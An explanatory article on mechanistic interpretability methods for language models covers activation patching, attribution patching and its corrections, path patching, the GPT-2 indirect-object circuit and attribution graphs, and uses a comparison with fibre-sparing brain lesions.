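Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian corruption with replacing key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". An influential earlier study had used Gaussian corruption to argue that models recall facts in middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 with Gaussian corruption, but a much weaker one when they replaced words. Across different group sizes, Gaussian corruption gave a peak two to five times higher. But on addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J, word replacement produced the sharper peak.

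They suspect that noise disrupts the model's ordinary workings as well as removing information. Part of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small's "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When word replacement made the other name correct, they attended to that name in the same way. After Gaussian noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers recovered the full logit difference after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise level is also hard to choose, because with slightly too little noise the model still answers correctly and there is nothing to restore.

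The choice of metric can also change which token position appears to matter more. Using Gaussian corruption, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of patching MLP layers at different subject tokens. The total effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times that at the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

One reason is that probabilities don't change in proportion to logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A probability also can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. When they measured probability, they missed a head that works against the correct answer, but they found it when they measured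 logit difference. They recommend logit difference and word replacement where possible. Their experiments used only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### A patch reveals only differences

As with the prompts about Merkel and Biden, patching misses any part that outputs the same numbers in both runs, even if the answer depends on it.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task" for this reason. In its experiments on multiple-choice questions, some corrupted prompts change the symbol of the correct option and others change its content, so the two can be traced separately.

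Even within one task, the parts an intervention identifies can depend on how the prompt is changed, and so can the resulting diagram of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Using logit difference, they detected one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John" to "Mary", along with three of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, they detected all three name movers and none of the other four heads.

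Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes to the prompts for exploring what individual components track, and a wide range of changes for checking a complete hypothesis. Patching a second set of prompts takes little work compared with building an explanation on the wrong contrast.

### Estimating many patches at once

Each patch needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per position. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all their effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

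Let $a$ be a component's activation in the run to be patched, $a'$ the replacement and $Y$ the metric. The estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial Y / \partial a$ gives the rate at which the metric changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the patch assumes this rate stays the same from $a$ to $a'$.

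That assumption fails when the model's response is nonlinear. Suppose the metric is an attention weight given by $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and a patch moves the score $s$ from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.500, a change of −0.498. But the slope at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the estimated change is $0.0025 \times (-6) = -0.015$, which would make an important component look negligible.

Kramár and colleagues found that such saturated attention was a common reason attribution patching missed components. Another was cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5, and overestimating the indirect effect by 11% brings the estimated total to about zero. They deal with the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and with the second by repeating the estimate with the gradient blocked at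 a different layer each time. In Nanda's own tests on GPT-2 small, attribution patching worked well for attention heads and most layer outputs, but badly for the first MLP layer and for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes a lot at once.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, and much less to the curve at the patched component itself. Writing $\delta = a' - a$ and $\Delta$ for the true effect, they split the error into two parts:

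$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, which describes how the gradient changes. One extra backward pass gives the first term without computing the whole matrix, and adding that term corrects the estimate. For large patches, the method divides the change into several steps and corrects each one. In the attention example, a single correction improves the estimate only from −0.015 to −0.059, while five steps give −0.488, close to the true −0.498.

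The table shows their average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and "facts" is factual recall.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
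| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step more than doubled the error. The correction barely helps for facts, perhaps partly because those tests replaced a word with a random token, which is a cruder change than swapping two names.

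Errors of this size can change which parts are identified as belonging to a circuit. One GPT-2 head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of all flagged estimates were off by that much.

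Another remedy is to measure some effects exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) reduced the error on single prompts in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from other prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in two Qwen models, but the same approach increased the error by 52% on the names task in one of them. Attribution patching is still best used to shortlist components for exact patching, and a component's absence from the shortlist is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

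### What a positive or a null result licenses

An exact patch supports a narrow claim about the prompts, replacement value and metric used.

| Result | Claim for the tested prompt pairs |
|---|---|
| Denoising restores the answer | This component's clean value is enough to restore the measured share of the metric in the corrupted run |
| Denoising changes nothing | Its clean value is not enough by itself in the corrupted run |
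| Noising breaks the answer | Giving this component its corrupted value lowers the metric by the measured amount in the clean run |
| Noising changes nothing | In the clean run, the model can do without this component's clean value |

A positive result in either direction shows that the output responds to something at that component that differs between the prompts. It does not show whether the component computed that signal or only relayed it, or whether the component does the same job in other text. Nanda mentions a head in a four-layer model that did two different jobs within one task, completing Python documentation.

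A component can matter even if patching it gives a null result. Its activation may have been the same in both runs, its direct and indirect effects may have cancelled, or later components may have compensated for the change. A component can matter even if both denoising and noising it give null results. Suppose three components are all 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the model gives the right answer whenever at least two of them are 1. Denoising any one leaves the other two at 0, so the answer stays wrong, and noising any one leaves the other two at 1, so the answer stays right. Every single-component test is null, although the answer depends entirely on these three components. Detecting that dependence requires patching at least two of them together.

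## Why does a strong effect at a place not show that the signal began there?

Patching one component at a time can miss components that the answer depends on, and it can give the highest score to one that only passed the answer along. When a patch at the word "in" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the score measures how much of the difference between the two prompts passes through that place, regardless of where the difference arose.

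### Every link in a chain gets the same score

Suppose component A looks up the landmark's city, B copies A's output, and C copies B's. Each outputs 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum. Only C affects the logits directly, adding 8 to the logit difference when it outputs 1.

| Experiment | A | B | C | Logit difference | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | |
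| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Denoise A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Denoise C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1.0 |

Noising doesn't distinguish the three components either. Giving any one of them its corrupted value lowers the logit difference from 8 to 0. Only A found the city, yet each kind of patch gives the same result at all three components.

Casadei, Mullapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Causal Mediation for Complex Systems*, state the general result while developing a method for diagnosing faults in systems such as delivery networks. Mediators in series all have the same indirect effect. To see why, let $Z_1$ depend on the prompt, let each later $Z_i$ depend only on $Z_{i-1}$, and let the output $Y$ depend only on the last one, $Z_n$. If a researcher sets $Z_i$ to its clean value, $Z_{i+1}$ receives a clean input and so computes its own clean value,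 and the same happens at every later step. With $x$ as the corrupted prompt and $x'$ as the clean one,

$$IE_{Z_1} = IE_{Z_2} = \dots = IE_{Z_n} = Y(x') - Y(x)$$

The right-hand side has no term for what any link does to its input, so a link that performs a difficult lookup gets the same score as one that copies a number.

Choosing the earliest component with a full score doesn't solve the problem, because this rule always leads back to the prompt. The words "Eiffel Tower" come before A, and patching their starting vectors also recovers the whole difference.

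The scores along a route are exactly equal only when the signal cannot bypass any component on it. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past components as well as into them, so the scores usually differ. These differences depend on how much of the signal bypasses each component, so they don't show which component created it.

### A junction scores higher than its sources

Now suppose two components, A1 and A2, each independently find the city and supply 4 units of an 8-unit logit difference. Component B adds their outputs and passes the sum on. The logit difference in the corrupted run is again 0.

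| Component patched | Logit difference after denoising | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 1.0 |

A researcher who ranks components by effect will put B first, even though the signal did not begin there. The gap between B's score and each source's score grows with the number of sources. If 20 components each supplied a twentieth of the signal, each would score 0.05 and might fall below the researcher's cutoff, in which case only B would be counted as important.

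A component that only relays a signal can score higher than the signal's sole origin. Suppose that A supplies all 8 units through B, while another component, D, reads A's output and subtracts 3 from the logit difference. The clean run then has a logit difference of 5. Denoising A restores both the 8 and the −3, for a score of 1.0. Denoising B restores the 8 without triggering D, for a score of 8/5 = 1.6. A component like D is plausible, since Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers have repeatedly found attention heads that work against the correct answer.

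*Weight Patching*, a study of how models follow instructions, warns against assuming that a signal began where its effect is strong. Its experiments on real models suggest that early components carry much of what instruction training changed, attention heads in the middle layers act as junctions that gather and route the resulting signals, and later components turn them into text. A middle-layer head could therefore look decisive in an activation experiment because it collects signals from many earlier parts. The evidence for the early components comes from moving weights from an instruction-trained model into its base version, so it is relative to that pair of models.

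### A late patch includes the work done before it

In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, an attention head brings "Nobel" to a neuron that needs both "Nobel" and "Peace" to produce "Prize". Denoising the neuron, which means patching in its activation from the clean run, restores "Prize" even though the head stays corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda give the general rule that a component patched in layer $N$ already reflects clean versions of everything in earlier layers. When both words differ between the runs, denoising the head alone does not restore "Prize", because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

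Changing the contrast between the prompts can make the head look as important as the neuron. Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel" with a random word and keeps "Peace". The neuron then lacks only the input that the head supplies, so denoising the head completely restores "Prize". The head and the neuron now act in sequence and have equal scores, even though the head only passes on a copy of a word from the prompt.

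Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a successful denoising patch identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of places that together carry everything needed for the answer. A circuit usually has several cross-sections. The neuron's output is one, and the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron together form another. Under noising, however, the model keeps answering "Prize" only if the researcher leaves all three connections intact, including the one from the head to the neuron.

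### Some results hold for every network

Every transformer has these two cross-sections, whatever it has learned. The first is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. The model computes the next word's logits from this vector alone, so copying it from the clean run into the corrupted run reproduces the clean output. The second is the set of starting vectors for all the words that differ between the prompts. Replacing these with the vectors from the clean run turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one.

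The recovered fraction at either place is therefore guaranteed to be 1.0, even in a network with random weights, provided the two runs give different outputs. Patching the whole residual stream at every position after any one layer guarantees the same result, because later layers have no other input.

Researchers often plot such results as a heat map, with a row for each layer, a column for each token and a colour for the recovered fraction. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, made such measurements with short family stories. In one story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model should complete the final sentence, "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", with "daughter". They changed one relationship word in each story and patched the original residual stream back in, one layer and position at a time.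 They point out that patching the changed word's starting vector, or the last token's final vector, would restore the prediction perfectly.

If the two prompts differ in only one word, the signal has to start at that word and end at the last token. This fixes two corners of the heat map before the experiment. A bright area in the last column near the final layer is therefore not evidence that the last layers computed the answer.

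### What the rest of a heat map can show

The cells between those corners do depend on the network. Curth and colleagues read them as follows:

- A full score at the changed word after some layer means that later layers still have to fetch the information from that position.
- A full score at the last token before the final layer means that this position already has everything it needs about the changed word.
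- A high score at a token in between means that the information passes through that token.

Curth and colleagues used these readings to study when information moves between positions. As the chain of family relations grew longer, pretrained models generally used more layers to combine the information, and began doing so earlier. The method did not guarantee this result. However, they set negative scores to zero, which hides any patch that pushed the model further towards the wrong answer.

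When information "moves" to a later token, it is copied, and the original stays in the earlier token's residual stream. The patching score at the earlier token falls once no remaining layer reads the information from there, because restoring it can no longer affect the output. A probe might still read the information easily at a position where patching has no effect.

Nanda gives an example of what such a map can and can't show. His clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes the answer "John". In GPT-2 small, the effect is at that changed name in the early layers and shifts to the last token around layers 7 and 8. Nanda calls the two ends of this pattern obvious, but he finds it interesting that the shift is sharp and that the signal doesn't stop at any token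 in between.

Two different computations could produce even that sharp shift. Earlier research on this model found that heads at the second "John" detect that the name is a repeat, and that other heads then send this result to the last token. But a model could instead send the name itself to the last token and handle the repeat there, by copying every earlier name except that one. Nanda says the patching results fit both mechanisms equally well, because patching shows where information about the second name goes but not what the model does with it on the way.

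A search over individual heads can add its own bias. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) repeated the sweep on 30 prompt pairs, covering 12 layers and 15 positions, and then patched each attention head's output at the last token. The three highest-scoring heads were the name movers. Because the search patched heads only at the last token, it favoured those that act at the end of the sentence. It could not find a head that detects the repeated name where that name occurs, several words earlier.

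Patching the residual stream at a position also replaces, all at once, everything that has accumulated there. As Rogers explains in a tutorial on the method, the sweep can show where decisive information is, but not which attention head or MLP layer produced it.

### Lesions that cut passing fibres

Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem. If an animal loses an ability after surgeons remove a brain area, the cells in that area may have supported the ability. But the surgery may also have cut fibres of passage, which are nerve fibres that connect other areas and only pass through this one.

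The orbitofrontal cortex is a region at the front of the brain, above the eyes. Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex had been removed by suction struggled to change their choices when rewards changed and showed less fear of snakes. Many researchers concluded that the region holds back inappropriate responses. Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, tested this by injecting toxins that kill nerve cells but spare passing fibres. They destroyed an average of 77% of the region in seven monkeys and compared them with 12 monkeys that had no surgery. For two of the tests, they also had scores from three monkeys in the earlier suction experiments.

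| Test | Removal by suction | Fibre-sparing lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Switch choices when the rewarded object changes, nine times in a row | Many more errors than controls | As good as controls |
| Reach past a toy snake to get food | Less fear than controls | As much fear as controls |
| Avoid objects linked to a food the monkey has just eaten its fill of | Impaired | Impaired to a similar degree |

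The last row shows that the injections had damaged something the monkeys needed. The region seems necessary for updating the value of a choice, and the other two impairments apparently came from the damaged fibres.

To check this, the researchers removed only a narrow strip of tissue at the back of the region, where many fibres pass, in three monkeys. This reproduced both of the missing impairments. On the switching task, these monkeys did about as badly as those that had lost the whole region, even though they had practised the task before. The groups were small, and the operation removed cells along with fibres, so this experiment alone can't prove that the fibres were responsible.

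Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, later looked for the fibre damage directly. They removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction from one side of the brain in three macaques and stained for an enzyme that marks fibres carrying the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Staining was weaker on the operated side in the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal area also linked to switching choices. It did not differ between sides in a comparison area that gets most of its acetylcholine from local cells. The result shows that suction damages such fibres, but the researchers did not test these animals' behaviour, so it does not show that this loss caused the impairments.

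The region may still have some role in self-control despite the monkey findings. *Optogenetic Inhibition of the Orbitofrontal Cortex Disrupts Inhibitory Control during Stop-Change Performance* reports that disrupting excitatory cells in this region impaired inhibitory control in male rats. The species, task and method all differed, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

Replacing the entire residual stream at one position is a lot like removal by suction, because it changes both what the components at that position computed and what was only passing through. Replacing one component's output is closer to the fibre-sparing lesion, since the rest of the stream continues as before. The comparison is less apt for attention heads, though, because a head's output may be a copy of content from another position. Replacing that output can then have a strong effect even though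 the signal began elsewhere.

### A relay is still a cause

One could object that a relay is also a cause. If C in the chain had failed to copy the answer, the model would not have said "Paris", and that seems to be all anyone means by a cause.

Mueller and colleagues take their definition of causal dependence from the philosopher David Lewis, who later extended it to chains of causes and effects. One event depends on another if it would happen when the other happens and would not happen otherwise. A relay on the only route to the output meets this definition as well as the origin does, so it is correct to call the relay a cause and to call it necessary for the answer on the tested prompts. But meeting the definition does not show that the signal began at the relay.

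A relay may even be the best place to act. In the junction example, blocking B removes all 8 units of the signal, while blocking A1 removes only 4. Someone who wants to detect the signal can watch B instead of finding every source. Casadei and colleagues target intermediate steps in the same way in their study of late deliveries at Amazon. In their model, giving drivers 50% more experience would prevent 965 late deliveries through earlier arrival at the depot and 730 through faster loading. Managers can't give new drivers experience instantly, so the researchers recommend arrival reminders and help with loading. This advice can be sound even though the delays began with drivers' inexperience.

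Identifying a relay doesn't show how the content it passes on arose. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses a request has recognised that the request is toxic, or has only reacted to a superficial cue such as the name of a demographic group. Suppose that either process sends the same "refuse" signal through the same attention head. Patching that head would reverse the refusal in both cases, with the same score. But a model that recognises toxicity is much more likely to behave sensibly on new requests, while one that reacts to the name might refuse a harmless question about the group and answer a harmful one that doesn't mention it.

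Some relays do explain part of the model's behaviour, because they pass content on only under certain conditions. Suppose a head copies the city to the last token for prompts about location but not for prompts about height. That head helps explain why the model outputs "Paris" for the location prompts and not the others, but it doesn't explain how the model got from the Eiffel Tower to Paris. To explain that, a researcher has to find out what the head's input was and whether it already contained the city.

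## How can a signal be traced to the part that produced it?

Patching the whole residual stream also replaces content that was only passing through, so a researcher has to test a head separately from the stream to learn whether it computed the city or only carried it.

### Testing a single component

The easiest improvement is to patch only the vector that a component adds to the residual stream. In a corrupted run, the researcher replaces the output of one head or MLP layer with its output from the clean run and leaves the rest of the residual stream corrupted. This assumes that later layers respond normally to one clean vector among corrupted ones.

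That run restores the component's output while its inputs stay corrupted. A second test adds the opposite run, in which the component receives clean inputs but the researcher holds its output at the corrupted value. If the answer survives, those inputs have another way to influence it. (The two runs are denoising and noising, applied to one component's output.)

A third test compares what a probe can read from the component's inputs with what it can read from the output. If the city is already in the inputs, the component may only have relayed it.

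In both networks below, A looks up the city, and the logit difference is 8 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In one network, A's signal adds 5 to the logit difference directly, and B reads the same signal and adds another 3. In the other, A's signal can reach the output only through B.

| Test | B amplifies A's signal | B is A's only route | A, in either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole residual stream after the component | 8 | 8 | 8 |
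| Restore only the component's output, with corrupted inputs | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Supply clean inputs, with the component's output corrupted | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the city readable in the component's inputs? | Yes | Yes | No |

The interventions show that most of the signal bypasses B when B is an amplifier. But when B is the signal's only route, intervening on B gives exactly the same numbers as intervening on A, and only comparing their inputs and outputs shows which one identified the city.

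That comparison is also the easiest to get wrong. If a part's inputs hold the city in a form the probe can't read, the part will seem to have produced the city when it only passed it along. The opposite error occurs when the probe does the lookup itself, because the city then appears to be in the inputs already, even though the part produced it. For an attention head, the inputs include every position it attends to, not just the one where it writes.

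To check whether a component relays the city or looks it up from the landmark, a researcher can intervene on its inputs, changing the city to "Rome" but leaving the landmark as it was. A relay then outputs "Rome", while a component that looks up the landmark still outputs "Paris". This works only if the researcher can edit the city without changing the landmark.

### Direct logit attribution

A model has too many components to test all of them this way, so researchers usually start at the output and work backwards. Direct logit attribution gives them a starting point. Because the final residual stream is a sum, each component's share of the logit difference is

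$$\text{share}_c = \frac{o_c \cdot (w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}})}{\sigma}$$

Here $o_c$ is what the component adds at the last position, the two $w$ vectors convert the residual stream into the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", and $\sigma$ is the final rescaling factor, which the researcher treats as fixed. The calculation needs one ordinary run and no patching.

The method credits only the last component to write the signal. If A can act only through B, then B's share is 8 and A's is 0, even though A found the city.

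### Path patching

To get from B back to A, a researcher needs to measure single connections. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for this. It takes an original prompt, an altered prompt, a sending head and a receiver:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and save the value that the receiver would now take.
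3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to that saved value, and let everything after it respond.

The change in the logit difference shows how much the output depends on what the sender sends to the receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or a head's query, key or value input. A head computes a query at the position where it writes, and a key and a value at each position it could read. The match between query and key determines where the head attends, and the value determines what information it moves to the position where it writes.

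Path patching distinguishes the two networks in the table. The direct path from A to the output carries 5 points when B is an amplifier and none when A reaches the output only through B. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for this purpose because ordinary patching shows that both A and B matter in either network.

A "direct" path in this procedure can still run through MLP layers, because they recompute their outputs in step 2. If an MLP layer between two heads turned a country into its capital, the result would look like a direct connection between the heads.

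Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream has four paths from input to output. Giving each path its own copy of the input $x$ turns the network into

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Feeding the altered prompt into $x_3$ alone tests whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ produced. To test a complete explanation, the researcher feeds other text into every path that the explanation treats as unimportant and measures how much the output changes.

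They tried this on induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head helps the model predict "athan". In the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head attends to tokens whose mark matches the current token. In a two-layer model, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. A revised set that included paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position explained 48.6%.

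Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that localization "does not consider what computations" the parts of a network perform. If path patching traces a signal in part B to part A, the researcher still has to compare A's inputs with its output to learn what A computes.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object of a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The altered prompts used for patching contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

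The search began with paths from each head to the logits. Three heads, called name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and contribute strongly to the right answer. To check that they copy names, the researchers took the vector at a name early in the model, applied a name mover's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. The same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head, so the name movers relay the name they attend to.

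Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads that help them attend to "Mary" and not "John". These are called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). Corrupting the paths from these heads to the queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John".

They could be sending the name to avoid, or the position to avoid. The researchers separated these by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences with a different name, a different order of names, or both. The results fitted

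$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reverse. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. The last token receives mostly information about where the repeated name first occurred and, to a lesser extent, the name itself, which patching one position at a time could not have shown.

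The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from another part of the network. Path patching into their values identified four heads at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John", and the other two are induction heads that attend to the word after it.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the position signal starts with these four heads by replacing their outputs with those from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences that repeated a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So the four heads supply most of the position signal, which the S-inhibition heads copy.

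The full circuit has 26 heads, including three with less clear attention patterns that the researchers think amplify the position signal.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Mark that word as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Find the word after the first "John" and signal the position |
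| S-inhibition | 4 | Last token | Copy the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last token | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last token | Take over if a researcher disables the name movers |

So the origin depends on which content one traces. The name movers copy "Mary" from the prompt, but the signal that makes them copy that name rather than "John" starts at the second "John".

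Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. For faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. For minimality, they checked that each head in the circuit mattered after they removed some suitable set of other heads, and each contributed at least 1%. For completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The two gave similar results when random sets were removed, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore does the task well but lacks some parts that the model can use.

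The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong name more often. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were repeated, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

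The main gap in the tracing is that it left out the MLP layers. Removing every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's interpretability team built a method that includes the MLP layers and traces a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it in five steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It consists of millions of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.
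2. Fit the substitute to one prompt. Keep the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original run, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP output. The substitute now gives exactly the model's output on this prompt.
3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.
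5. Suppress or boost features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

The fixed attention patterns make the edges simple. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. Feature $t$'s input is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A researcher can therefore read off how much each earlier feature contributed, which is a large advantage over patching connections one at a time.

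*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the "Texas" features.

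This was tested in the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but hardly affected the "Texas" features. Suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

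The swap is a version of the input test described earlier. The prompt still said Dallas, but changing the state produced Sacramento, so later layers must have derived the capital from the state. If they had only been relaying an "Austin" the model had already worked out, the answer should not have changed to Sacramento.

However, some of the agreement in such tests is automatic, because the procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. The direct effects on features before that layer therefore have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects on the model's answers the best evidence.

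### Where the graph stops

The coverage figures show how much these graphs leave out. Some come from a smaller 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for development.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the substitute without error terms picks the model's next token, 18-layer model | About 50% of test prompts |
| Error in reproducing MLP outputs, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Error in reproducing MLP outputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
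| Completeness, example graph (how far known nodes, not error terms, account for the important nodes' inputs) | 0.80 |
| Replacement score, same graph (how much influence on the output traces all the way back to the prompt) | 0.61 |
| Prompts that gave the researchers satisfying insight, Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |

Error terms have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a malware request written in scrambled letters, which the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't find where the refusal features got their input.

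The substitute can also put a signal in the wrong layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate features for each layer showed a seven-step chain of only "Copenhagen" features. The standard version merged these into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph doesn't show this.

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it also can't show why a head attended where it did. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to it.

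### Tracing attention and mapping connections

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A head's attention score, before the model turns scores into weights, depends on the residual stream at two positions. Writing each as a sum of features splits the score into pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

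$a_i$ is a feature's activation at the attending position, and $b_j$ is a feature's activation at the position it may attend to. The $v$ vectors are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix for comparing them.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads responded partly to a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed that feature on "Sally", but only where those heads compute their attention. The model stopped copying "Sally" and instead predicted typical names for aunts.

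The researchers also found a case where attention heads, which often relay content, seem to create it. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes". Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they clash. Changing "yellow" to "red" only in these heads' queries flipped the answer to "No". The heads apparently produce the judgement that the colour is right or wrong, and the researchers found no clear sign that the model first recalls a banana's colour and then compares.

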